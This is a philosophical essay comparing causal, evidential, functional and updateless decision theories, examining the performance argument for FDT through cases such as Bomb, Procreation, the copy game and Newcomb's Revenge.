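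A game with two envelopes shows what is wrong with imagining this. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the player would take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor in this game is right 90 percent of the time. Following the new proposal, Chloe takes X seven times in eight and averages $11.25, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe could also have taken Y every time, which counts against saying that she did as well as anyone could have in her long run. By saying so, she would also give up the search for a single long run in which to compare everyone.

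Her final proposal lets each person keep her own long run but changes what we measure. Chloe asks how much money an act squanders, meaning how much more the alternative would have brought in the same circumstances:

CL(A) = CER(not-A | A) − CER(A | A)

This is the act's "Chloe loss", and a negative loss means that the act creates wealth. In a choice between two options, A is irrational if CL(A) > CL(not-A), so a rational person squanders as little as she can. The proposal gives these results:

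| Choice | Average payoff | Average payoff of the alternative in the same long run | Chloe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Two-boxing is now rational, and so is opening either door, because the player can't avoid squandering $60. Elsewhere, Gallow defends this way of choosing between two options, and Weatherson used this version of CDT in his game with the coin. It does worse in the envelope game, where Chloe must take X and average $10 while Erica takes Y and gets $20. Chloe accepts this. She says that the world can make rational people poor, and that the wealth a person's choices create is what indicates rationality.

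She has two good arguments for measuring wealth this way. The first is that we don't call an heir a wise investor just because he is rich. We ask what his fortune would have been if he had invested differently. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor deposits the contents of the opaque box in the player's bank account the day before the player decides whether to take the $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 plainly adds nothing to the player's fortune. Erica agrees that this version doesn't differ from the original in any relevant way, so she can't easily say that one-boxing earns a million dollars there.

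Erica still isn't persuaded, and she doesn't have to be. She grants that the predictor could have made all his forecasts before the first round, and that leaving the thousands behind doesn't cause the millions to be there. But leaving the thousands is evidence that the millions are there, and she thinks that is enough for her choice to get the credit for them. Chloe's measure rules this out by holding K fixed when comparing an act with the alternative. A follower of EDT who accepted the measure would be agreeing that she should get no credit for a full box, which is the point Erica and Chloe disagree about.

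A follower of FDT has an easier solution, because she can keep Chloe's formula and still accept that rational choices create wealth. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain, her theory calculates expected value just as CDT does, but counts different things as within the agent's influence. For her, K includes the predictor's method and accuracy but not his forecast, since the forecast depends on her decision function. If she had taken both boxes, she would have averaged $101,000 instead of $900,000. One-boxing then has a Chloe loss of $101,000 − $900,000 = −$799,000. By her reckoning, she has created $799,000 and Chloe has squandered the same amount.

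## What is scored, and by which probabilities

Philosophers who agree about which agents faced the same problem may still disagree about how to measure success. They could measure how a single act turned out, how an agent fares over her whole life, or how good her policy looked before anything happened. The performance argument needs a measure that bears on whether a theory is correct. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures and never choose between them.

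### Several measures of success

MacAskill likes the general idea of judging theories by "utility achieved", but he finds the phrase ambiguous. In some passages, Yudkowsky and Soares mean the utility a theory's followers get over their lives. In others, they mean the average utility an agent would get by facing one dilemma repeatedly. They also write about what followers get "in expectation", without saying when to calculate the expectation, and about what theories tend to achieve in practice. Elsewhere they count only results in fair problems. They praise an agent called Fiona for considering worlds in which she would have observed something else, although this may leave her worse off in the actual world. These measures can conflict, for example when an agent sees that two transparent boxes are both full but leaves the $1,000 behind.

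Schwarz reads Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. MacAskill thinks they most often judge a theory by the utility an agent would get over her lifetime from using it to make decisions. On these readings, FDT would answer the question of which decision procedure is best to have.

### Right acts and useful procedures

A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play badly if she thinks about nothing else. She will do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between a *criterion of rightness*, which says what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, which is a way of deciding what to do. According to act utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. A utilitarian might still do more good by keeping her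 promises and being kind to her friends than by calculating the effects of everything she does.

MacAskill regards CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness for acts. If FDT is instead a theory of which procedure is best, and judges acts only by whether they conform to that procedure, then he says it is "not playing the same game" and finds it odd to compare the three as rivals. FDT might be the best procedure to have even if CDT is right about which acts are rational. This is an objection to premise 2 of the performance argument, and it would still apply if everyone agreed on a definition of fairness and FDT did best on every fair problem.

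He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. Nobody could work through the calculations of any of the three theories at every moment, so the best procedure for a human being would consist mostly of rough rules of thumb. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the essay, replies that we can avoid this problem by evaluating something smaller, the output of an algorithm given certain inputs. This makes FDT a criterion of rightness too, but for outputs rather than acts.

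MacAskill raises another difficulty for the argument about the beloved daughter, which is that the best procedure depends on the circumstances. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem, and the predictor died long ago. If her father can't see into the opaque box, he will hope that she takes only that box. If he can see into it and she can't, he will hope that she takes both, because that would get her another $1,000. Her situation is the same in both cases, so his hopes depend on what *he* knows.

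MacAskill adds that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. A commenter objects that she either has the gene or doesn't, whatever decision theory she follows. The disagreement seems to come from an ambiguity in "hope". Hearing that she avoids smoking would be good news about her genes, but it wouldn't make her any healthier. A causalist can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that the daughter's allegiance to FDT is "great news" without thinking that good news makes a choice rational.

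*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) tries to avoid relying on one set of circumstances by scoring theories across many problems. It replies to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), an attack on FDT by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Each problem gets a weight, and a theory's total is the weighted sum of its followers' payoffs. For every being who gives $1,000,000 only to followers of CDT, we can imagine another who gives it only to followers of FDT. If we give these two problems the same weight, they add the same amount to each theory's total. The unfair problems then cancel out, leaving fair ones such as Newcomb's problem, where followers of FDT get $1,000,000 and followers of CDT get $1,000 if the predictor is perfect.

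This is a good reason to ignore rigged problems if we have no idea which way someone has rigged them. But someone who lived among people hostile to FDT would have no reason to give both problems the same weight. The total also measures how useful it is to have a procedure, and MacAskill says CDT was never about that. One commenter on the post thinks CDT is about which act is most rational in a particular situation, while FDT is about which algorithm is most rational across all situations. When someone replies that surely everyone prefers not to die in a desert, the commenter asks whether we are comparing the outcomes of one decision or of having an algorithm.

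### Global CDT

MacAskill agrees with FDT's defenders that academic decision theorists say too little about what sort of agent to be. But he thinks CDT can answer that question too. On the view he calls *global* CDT, we evaluate acts, characters, rules and anything else by their causal expected utility.

He illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under Global CDT, defecting is the right act, but the right sort of person to be can also be someone who cooperates, for example if others can tell what she is like and only give trustworthy people the chance to cooperate. MacAskill doesn't think this makes one thing both rational and irrational, because cooperating is irrational and the disposition that leads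 to it is rational.

Global CDT therefore accounts for much of FDT's success, but it evaluates acts differently from FDT. On this view, it is good to be the sort of person who pays her rescuers, but the act of paying is still irrational if nothing further depends on it.

### Bomb

MacAskill's main example against FDT is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but it may contain a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast her choice, with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and nothing if she forecast Left. She also left a note saying that she forecast Right and that there is a bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever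 predict her choices again.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. A follower of FDT takes Left, knowing that it will kill her. She reasons that if her algorithm were to output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

To see how this could be good advice by any standard, we have to evaluate it from before the prediction. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. We'll assume that the predictor forecasts what she would do if she found a bomb, and that she takes Left whenever Left is empty.

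| What she would do on finding a bomb | Expected loss before the prediction | Loss once she has read the note |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × D | D |
| Take Right | Just under $100 | $100 |

Left is the better policy by prior expected value as long as D, the dollar equivalent of how bad burning to death would be for her, is less than about $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶. If D were a trillion dollars, the risk would carry an expected loss of only a trillionth of a dollar. But once she has read the note, Left means certain death and Right costs $100.

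MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would get her should choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility to do this. If we are never completely certain, he says, we could write a similar principle for near certainty.

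One commenter objects that the principle assumes CDT. That isn't quite right, since followers of EDT accept it too. But it does rule out leaving the $1,000 when both transparent boxes are full, and paying the driver after she has brought you to the city. Anyone who agrees with FDT about those cases has to reject the principle, so it can't serve as a neutral premise in an argument against them.

Bomb might still persuade her by showing how badly she can fare if she follows her view. Another commenter suspects that the horror of the example distracts us, because most people wouldn't press a button for $100 if it had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps raising the error rate. If the predictor errs 1 percent of the time, the policy of taking Left loses $10 on average and the policy of taking Right loses $99.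 Once the agent has read the note, Left costs $1,000 and Right costs $100. Taking Left now seems much less outrageous, although the structure is the same. But someone who thinks the best policy settles what to do should think so at any stakes, so a defender of FDT can't set the original version aside.

### Demski's defence

Demski says FDT is supposed to do well as measured by expected utility under the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill finds it striking that the FDT paper doesn't mention this, and Demski concedes that the paper "dropped the ball" by not giving a simple setting where the claim is precise. He prefers updateless decision theory (UDT) for making the claim precise. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy with the highest prior expected value.

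On this view, an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then says it was irrational to bet. Another commenter, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compares MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the gambler and the passengers learn the bad news when they have no choice left, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right.

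The same commenter gives a better example, in which the loser does have a choice. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, his $200 against her $100. Either side can refuse to pay afterwards, but the predictor pays only if he forecasts that she would have paid after a loss. If she would pay, she averages 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50. If she would back out, she gets nothing whether she wins or loses. Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to back out once she has lost, so someone known to follow it can't profit from the bet. A causalist can grant this and still call it irrational to pay after a loss.

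Demski also objects to how MacAskill sets up the case. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should explain how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they deal with that whole process, which he calls the "construction". Only about one in a trillion trillion agents who would take Left ever finds a bomb, and MacAskill's case begins with her. If MacAskill had left out the predictor and said only that Left kills the agent and Right costs $100, followers of CDT and EDT would see no relevant difference, but a follower of FDT would see a completely different problem and take Right.

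We can make this precise by drawing a problem as a tree, with branches for chance events and for one player's choices. UDT scores a complete strategy from the start of the tree, while CDT also requires each choice to be the best one from the point where the player makes it. Demski says this setting needs no definition of fairness because it can't represent an unfair problem. The setting makes his claim clearer, but the claim is still trivial because payoffs in such a tree depend only on strategy and chance, so policy-based fairness is already assumed.

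### Avocado or hummus

MacAskill thinks prior expected value is a bad measure even in ordinary choices. Suppose he used to believe he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and learned that he prefers hummus. An avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility by his prior, but he should obviously choose hummus.

Demski replies that the agent uses the prior to score policies, and a policy can respond to what the agent learns. Suppose MacAskill's prior gave a 70 percent chance that he prefers avocado, and that he gets 1 unit of utility from the sandwich he prefers and 0 from the other. Always choosing avocado has a prior expected value of 0.7, and always choosing hummus has 0.3. Choosing whichever he turns out to prefer has a value of 1, so under the best policy he chooses hummus now that he has learned he prefers it.

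This answers the objection and also shows why Bomb is different. What MacAskill would eat if he preferred avocado has no effect on how much he enjoys his hummus. His best policy is therefore to make the best choice given whatever he learns, and he can find it by updating on the evidence as usual. In Bomb, what the agent would do on finding a bomb affects how likely she is to find one. If we judge her response only by what happens after she finds the bomb, we leave out this effect, which is the reason for choosing Left in advance.

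### What does the simulation see?

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, points out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. Suppose she sees no bomb. She will take Left, since it is safe and free, and the predictor will leave the real box empty. If the real agent nevertheless finds a bomb, the predictor must have made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. Taking Right in response can't affect the cases where the box is empty, because the predictor never simulated the agent's response to a bomb. So UDT also recommends Right, and there is no disagreement.

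Now suppose the simulated agent does see a bomb. Then an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about whoever is having her present thoughts, she will take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real. If she is simulated, the choice doesn't matter to her, since she will stop existing as soon as she makes it. UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness. It evaluates whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so it effectively makes her care about her copies. Dai thinks this is acceptable for an AI, which we needn't build with selfish values, but may be a problem for humans, who plausibly have them.

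Someone answers that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai replies that she could point out she hasn't bound herself, and he isn't sure how to answer her unless her values are somehow mistaken.

Dai's second version also undermines MacAskill's use of Guaranteed Payoffs. If the simulated agent reads the same note and feels just as certain that she is about to burn, she is wrong. The real agent has no better evidence, so she shouldn't be certain either, and the principle doesn't apply. But the predictor may be able to forecast accurately without simulating anyone who has experiences. The real agent could then be sure that she is real, and MacAskill's objection would stand.

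### Is the prior a neutral standard?

Before the prediction, a causalist who could choose her future behaviour would choose to take Left, because that would cause the predictor to leave the box empty. She accepts the calculation in the middle column of the table, but she doesn't accept that the probabilities she held then should determine what she does now that she knows more. To say that a rational act is one that belongs to the best policy would again just restate FDT.

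Using earlier probabilities isn't enough to favour Left. Suppose the predictor has already made her forecast, but the agent hasn't looked in the box and thinks there is a bomb in it with probability *p*. If the agent scores the two policies with the forecast held fixed, taking Left if there is a bomb has an expected loss of *p* × D, and taking Right if there is one has an expected loss of *p* × $100. Right is better whenever *p* is above zero and D is more than $100. Left scores better only if the agent lets the forecast vary with her policy. So prior expected value favours FDT only if we also accept FDT's account of which things depend on the agent.

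A follower of FDT therefore departs from CDT in two ways. She scores policies by earlier probabilities, and she treats the predictor's simulation as another place where she makes her choice. The second can matter even when nobody observes anything. If she plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself, she cooperates, because she takes herself to be choosing for both players.

It would be odd to argue from her good results that she is right to think of herself this way. If someone defined an agent by her genes, identical twins who cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma would count as one agent making a successful choice, but their success would hardly show that the definition is correct. A defender of FDT can reply that the genetic definition fails because identical twins often choose differently, whereas exact copies don't. This is fair, but the causalist already agrees that her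 copy will do what she does and denies only that she is choosing for it.

Demski has an argument that doesn't rely on FDT's own standard. If followers of CDT or EDT could pick a decision procedure for later problems, they would often pick FDT over their own theory, whereas a follower of FDT would keep FDT. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should contain the best acts, and CDT and EDT don't meet this requirement.

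This is something of a problem for a causalist, since by her own theory she should stop using it. But a criterion of rightness can be true even if it recommends a different procedure, just as act utilitarianism may recommend not calculating. The procedure the causalist would choose also differs slightly from FDT. She expects to benefit from changing how she decides only if someone will base a prediction on the change. If the predictor has already examined her and filled or emptied the boxes, CDT gives her no reason to become a one-boxer for that problem.

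### FDT as a theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that FDT's defenders should stop presenting it as a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that if you could commit to refusing a blackmailer who predicts you well, you should. The post recommends making a single "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then be about which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would be about how to make our future selves irrational when that benefits us.

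The post retells Bomb to make this more sympathetic. In its version, Right contains a glitter bomb whose mess would take hours to clean up, and the predictor has forecast what the agent would do on seeing the live bomb in Left. She is terrified and reaches for Right, but she can't bring herself to betray her commitment, so she takes Left and dies. She doesn't need to believe that she can change the past. Her choice is easier to understand as keeping faith with her past self than as calculating what is best for her.

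Global CDT also separates rational acts from useful dispositions, but the post objects that it covers too little. Suppose an agent first hears about a bet like the coin bet after the coin has landed against her, and she never considered such bets when forming her habits. No disposition she adopts now could win her anything. The great commitment would still require her to pay, since she would have agreed to pay if she had thought about it beforehand. The post says the academic theory closest to FDT is Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. But because Meacham's theory evaluates acts, it still implies that burning to death is rational.

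*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. He loses money if he attacks a company that won't pay, so he attacks only if he predicts payment. A company that always refuses is almost never attacked, but once in a trillion trillion times the criminal wrongly predicts payment and the company loses its data. In the post's words, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and its author doesn't think the word "rational" settles which of them is correct. The comparison makes a policy of refusal look sensible, but a real company also benefits from refusing because it deters later attackers. MacAskill ruled out any such benefit in Bomb by making his agent the last person in the universe.

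A causalist can accept most of the commitment reading, since it leaves her view of rational acts alone. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* complains that comparisons with FDT simply stipulate that followers of CDT cannot bind themselves psychologically. If they can, they can get many of the same benefits. Calling a problem fair would then mean only that a good enough commitment could be beneficial in it, which the causalist could also accept. But the performance argument would no longer show that FDT is the correct theory of rational choice. The commitment post doesn't settle for this either. It says that the usual defence of FDT is closer to the truth, but that justifying Left as the *correct* decision leads to metaphysical questions, such as whether we can change the past.

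The post calls the great commitment tautologically good, which goes too far. By CDT's standard, committing helps only if it affects what other people later predict or do. The post answers that nobody has been predicting us closely enough for earlier predictions to matter. That is probably true of ordinary people, but the predictor in Bomb is long dead. If the prediction came before the commitment, a causalist will say that the commitment can't remove the bomb and can only make the agent take it.

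## Cases where FDT is said to lose by its own standard

A fair problem in which followers of FDT do worse than their rivals would refute premise 1 of the performance argument. Bomb isn't such a problem, since the agent who burns to death has the better policy by prior expected value. But both critics and defenders of FDT have proposed other cases. For each one, we need to ask whether it is fair by the 2017 definition and who ends up better off.

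### Procreation

Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, there is a good chance that his father would have stayed childless and the man would never have existed. He would much rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A follower of CDT in his position reasons that nothing he does now can affect whether he was born, so he stays childless and has a much better life.

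Suppose a happy life is worth 100 units, a miserable one 60, and never existing 0. The man thinks it 50 percent likely that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If not, his father would have had him whatever the man chooses. Following FDT, he values having children at 60 and staying childless at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. He therefore has children and gets 60, while someone who follows CDT stays childless and gets 100.

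The problem seems fair, because any man in this position gets 100 if he stays childless and 60 if he has a child, whatever method he uses to decide, and his father followed FDT whichever theory the son follows.

Some commenters on Schwarz's review object that the case is impossible. If the father faced exactly the same choice as his son, his own father must have faced it too, and so on back through the generations. But the line has to start with someone who had no such reason to have children. If he followed FDT, he would have stayed childless, and none of his descendants would exist. One commenter adds that if the father's existence didn't depend on the choice in this way, he and his son faced different decisions, and FDT no longer links them.

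Schwarz answers that he never said the father faced the same choice, only that the man has reason to believe so. He sees no paradox in how CDT and EDT handle such a belief. He is willing to be corrected about FDT, but he wants to see someone apply the theory properly.

His answer seems right, and the man's belief can be accurate, as the 2017 definition requires. Suppose that half the men in this position have fathers who faced the same choice. Most lines of such fathers then go back only a generation or two before reaching a man who had children for ordinary reasons. The chance that ten fathers in a row faced the choice is less than one in a thousand, so we don't need an endless line of ancestors.

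Another commenter objects that the payoffs change with the agent's theory. A follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, but a follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and no life. But this describes the options according to FDT. A causalist will say that the follower of FDT already exists and could have had the good life too by staying childless.

Defenders of FDT have a revised version, Procreation*, in which the father follows whatever theory his son follows. Followers of FDT have children and are miserable, as before. But a follower of CDT whose father faced the choice was never born, because his father followed CDT too and stayed childless. If we count the unborn as getting 0, then with the numbers above, followers of FDT get 60 and followers of CDT average 50. Among people who exist, followers of CDT still lead by 100 to 60.

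Procreation* is also a fair problem, and FDT wins it if we count the unborn, but that doesn't cancel FDT's loss in the original Procreation. To dismiss that loss, a defender has to say that the original was the wrong comparison, and that we should have given the two sons different fathers.

### Alice wants her money back

Another case avoids the question of ancestors. A commenter on Schwarz's review proposed it, and Schwarz restated it more clearly. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She can't make him pay, and she can't harm him if he refuses. But she convinces him that on Monday she had just read the FDT paper and worked out whether, under FDT, he should return the $9 on Friday. If the answer had been no, she would have given him only $10. The answer was yes, and this amused her so much that she gave him $20.

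If Fred follows FDT, he compares $20 − $9 = $11 with $10 and returns the $9. If he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20. Alice gave him $20 on Monday in either case, because she looked only at what FDT recommends, not at what Fred would do. The commenter thinks this is fair by any normal definition, because Alice doesn't treat Fred differently based on which theory he follows. Anyone who returns the $9 ends with $11, and anyone who keeps it ends with $20.

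If Alice had instead predicted Fred's own behaviour, people who would keep the money would get only $10, and FDT's advice would be best. A follower of FDT treats the two versions alike because in both Alice has worked out what his decision function would output. This costs him $9 in the version where she would have given him the $20 anyway.

### The copy game

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give the simplest case of this kind in a footnote. Someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, but Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, might win it.

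Suppose each player presses a red or a green button and pays a $1,000 fine if the copy presses the same one. If Fiona would press red, so would her copy:

| Player | Button she or he presses | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona | Red | $1,000 |
| Anyone else who presses red | Red | $1,000 |
| Anyone who presses green | Green | None |

The fine depends only on which button a player presses, not on how the player chose it, so the game passes the policy-based fairness test. Yet Fiona can't avoid the fine by choosing green, because then her copy would choose green too.

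The four-step proof that nobody can beat an agent with the best policy still holds. The best policy in this game is to press green, and nobody does better than the people who press it. But Fiona doesn't have that policy, and no amount of good reasoning would give her a winning one. So premise 1 is false if policy-based fairness is the standard.

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 blog post, used the same idea against timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT. In its first problem, the predictor Omega says that it has already simulated a follower of TDT facing this problem. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if she took both. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. A real follower of TDT knows that she will do whatever the simulation did, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that the simulated agent took only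 box B, so they can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

The difference can be large. If box A holds $900,000, a follower of TDT still takes only box B and gets $1,000,000, while everyone else gets $1,900,000. According to the post, this problem is at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward depends on which boxes the agent picks and not on how she decides or what she would do in other situations.

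The post's second problem shows that randomizing, which a player might try in the button game by tossing a coin, doesn't always help. The agent may take only one of ten numbered boxes. Omega has simulated a follower of TDT many times and put $1,000,000 in the box she was least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if there was a tie. Her best strategy is to pick each box with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, and she has a 10 percent chance of getting it. Everyone else can work this out and be certain of getting the money by taking box 1.

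A commenter on the post objects that the agents don't face the same problem, because everyone except a follower of TDT knows that she isn't the simulated agent. A follower of TDT lacks this information because of what she is, not because of anything she decides. Another commenter agrees that this is unfair but says that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't capture it. Ahmed would also say that agents with different information face different problems. But a defender of FDT who adopts his rule can no longer compare agents who see a full transparent box with agents who see an empty one, and some of FDT's victories depend on that comparison.

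She might instead try to make herself slightly different from the simulated agent. If Omega reveals the exact program it ran, an agent whose program contains one extra comment knows that she isn't the simulation and can take both boxes. But if such small differences were enough in general to make agents' decisions count as separate, followers of nearly identical theories would no longer cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Omega could also build a new problem around each variant of the theory.

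The copy game doesn't support CDT either. We could replace Fiona's copy with a copy of Carl, and then Carl would always lose. We can do this to any theory, so no theory's followers do at least as well as everyone else in every problem where payoffs depend only on what people do. This is consistent with the optimality result for updateless decision theory, because in that result we can strengthen the agent's proof system to deal with a given rival, but any one version of the theory still loses in a problem built around a copy of itself.

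### Can a definition exclude the copy game?

Yudkowsky and Soares say the copy game is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They think we should compare her result against her own copy with Carl's result against *his* copy, in which case both would lose. But they admit they don't know a principled, general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

They present this as a technical obstacle to defining fairness, but it seems to be more than that, although they don't draw this conclusion themselves. If a defender of FDT counts the copy game as fair, she has to give up premise 1. If she excludes it, she has to say what is wrong with it, and she can't do so by pointing to how the payoffs respond to people's choices, because the game is unfair to Fiona in that the copy follows *her* theory.

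She could exclude problems that contain copies of followers of FDT, but nobody else would accept a rule that mentions one theory by name. Giving each player a copy of herself is better, since it treats the theories alike. Procreation* does the same by giving each son a father who follows the same theory as the son. But part of the environment then changes with the player, and a causalist can ask for a similar change to Newcomb's problem. If we may replace Fiona's copy to make the comparison fair, the causalist can say, we may also arrange for two-boxers to find box B full as often as one-boxers do. The defender will answer that the contents of the box depend on the agent's decision, which is what the causalist denies.

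Perhaps the best rule would exclude every problem that contains a copy of a particular agent, but allow those where the copy is always of whoever is playing. This rule doesn't mention FDT, and it protects Carl from his own copy too. Newcomb's problem would still count as fair because the predictor models whoever is choosing. But to apply the rule, we need to know whether two systems run the same decision function, and FDT's defenders have no general method for deciding that. A causalist also has no reason to treat copies specially, because she regards a copy in another room as another thing she can't affect.

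A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes another variation, taken from a follow-up post, whose setup treats the two theories evenly. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. It fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The CDT agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty on heads. The TDT agent takes one, so box B is full on tails. When real agents play, a TDT agent averages 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 and a CDT agent averages $501,000. If the TDT agent also took both boxes, box B would always be empty and each agent would get $1,000.

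One could reply that the follower of CDT is making an expensive mistake. If he also took only one box, both agents would always get $1,000,000. He comes out $1,000 ahead only because the one-boxer's choice helps both of them equally, while he also keeps the contents of box A. This is a good defence of her choice, on her own view of what she controls. But the performance argument rests on comparing how much the two agents get, and by that measure she does worse.

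The commenter who raises this variation thinks the important distinction isn't between fair and unfair problems. In some problems, "the best I can do is not necessarily the best anyone can do". A defender of FDT could call all such problems unfair, but that would exclude every case in which someone beats a follower of FDT who is doing the best they can. Premise 1 would then be very close to true by definition.

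### Newcomb's Revenge

The copy game punishes people for what they do in the game itself. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a demon who responds to what people would do in a different problem. Newcomb's Revenge again has two boxes, a transparent one with $1,000 and an opaque one. The demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. He has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and left it empty if she would take only one.

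Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because there is no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. But if the demon always predicts correctly, people who would one-box in the ordinary problem get $1,000, while those who would two-box in it get $1,001,000.

The 2017 definition excludes this case because the payoff depends on more than behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Yudkowsky and Soares had already set aside a mind reader who works in almost the same way. Schwarz doesn't see why his problem is any less fair than Newcomb's. He thinks the two look completely analogous, because in each a demon favours agents with a certain disposition.

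A causalist can recognize at least one difference between the two problems without accepting FDT. In Newcomb's problem the richer people choose differently from the poorer ones, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge they all make the same choice and still get different amounts, so Newcomb's Revenge fails the policy-based test. But she may reasonably doubt that this difference matters, because in both problems the demon has acted on a fact about her past self, and nothing she does now will change what is in the box.

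Bentham's Bulldog revived the case in 2026, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that a follower of FDT loses only if someone deceives her. The post assumes that the demon simulates the agent facing Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent and the real one can give different answers because they hear different descriptions of their situation:

| | Simulated agent takes one box | Simulated agent takes both |
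|---|---|---|
| Real agent takes one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Real agent takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If she knows all this in advance, including which simulations she might be in, she can see that taking both boxes in both situations is best. So she takes both even when she seems to be facing the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and she gets $1,001,000. The demon can make her lose only if the simulated agent believes she is really in Newcomb's problem. The post excludes such deception on the ground that it could make any theory win or lose.

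Commenters question why the simulated agent would know that someone is testing her for Newcomb's Revenge, since the demon then wouldn't learn what she would do in the ordinary problem. The post's author answers that the agent knows only that she might be a simulation, though she has accurate probabilities for the problems in which she could be one.

This also affects Newcomb's problem itself. Suppose an agent hears the usual description and thinks she is equally likely to be in the ordinary problem or to be tested by a demon for Newcomb's Revenge. We assume for simplicity that the predictions are perfect, and we also assume that she cares about the money the real agent gets.

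| Her answer to Newcomb's problem | If the problem is ordinary | If it is a test for Newcomb's Revenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

By FDT's own reasoning, she should take both boxes unless she thinks the ordinary problem is slightly more likely than the test. The post's author accepts this kind of result and illustrates it with a version where the revenge problem has much higher stakes. He concludes that if both problems are possible, FDT doesn't give a single answer to Newcomb's problem in isolation, because the answer depends on which problems are possible and how much weight we give each.

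So a well-informed follower of FDT doesn't lose Newcomb's Revenge if the demon works by simulation. But this reply makes it harder to say what "the dilemma at hand" is, since her answer in one problem now depends on which others she might be in. The reply also doesn't help if the demon forecasts people without simulating them, for example from a long record of their behaviour, because nobody then faces a simulated Newcomb's problem in which knowing about the demon could change their choice. An agent correctly forecast to one-box gets only $1,000, and a defender must again say that the problem is unfair because it rewards behaviour elsewhere.

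Defenders can add that such demons are rare. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that people often judge our character to decide whether to trust us, a situation like Newcomb's problem, but hardly ever punish us for being trustworthy. Schwarz replies that the argument relies on simple assumptions about what people want, and that fewer everyday situations resemble Newcomb's problem if people care about integrity, morality and their reputation as well as money.

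### Agent Simulates Predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast before she chooses. If she treats the forecast as settled, she will take both boxes. The predictor may be able to foresee this without simulating her in detail, and then he leaves box B empty. A simpler agent who can't work out the forecast takes one box and gets the million. It isn't clear whether a follower of FDT has to make the first agent's mistake, because the theory doesn't specify which calculations she should hold fixed while she considers her options.

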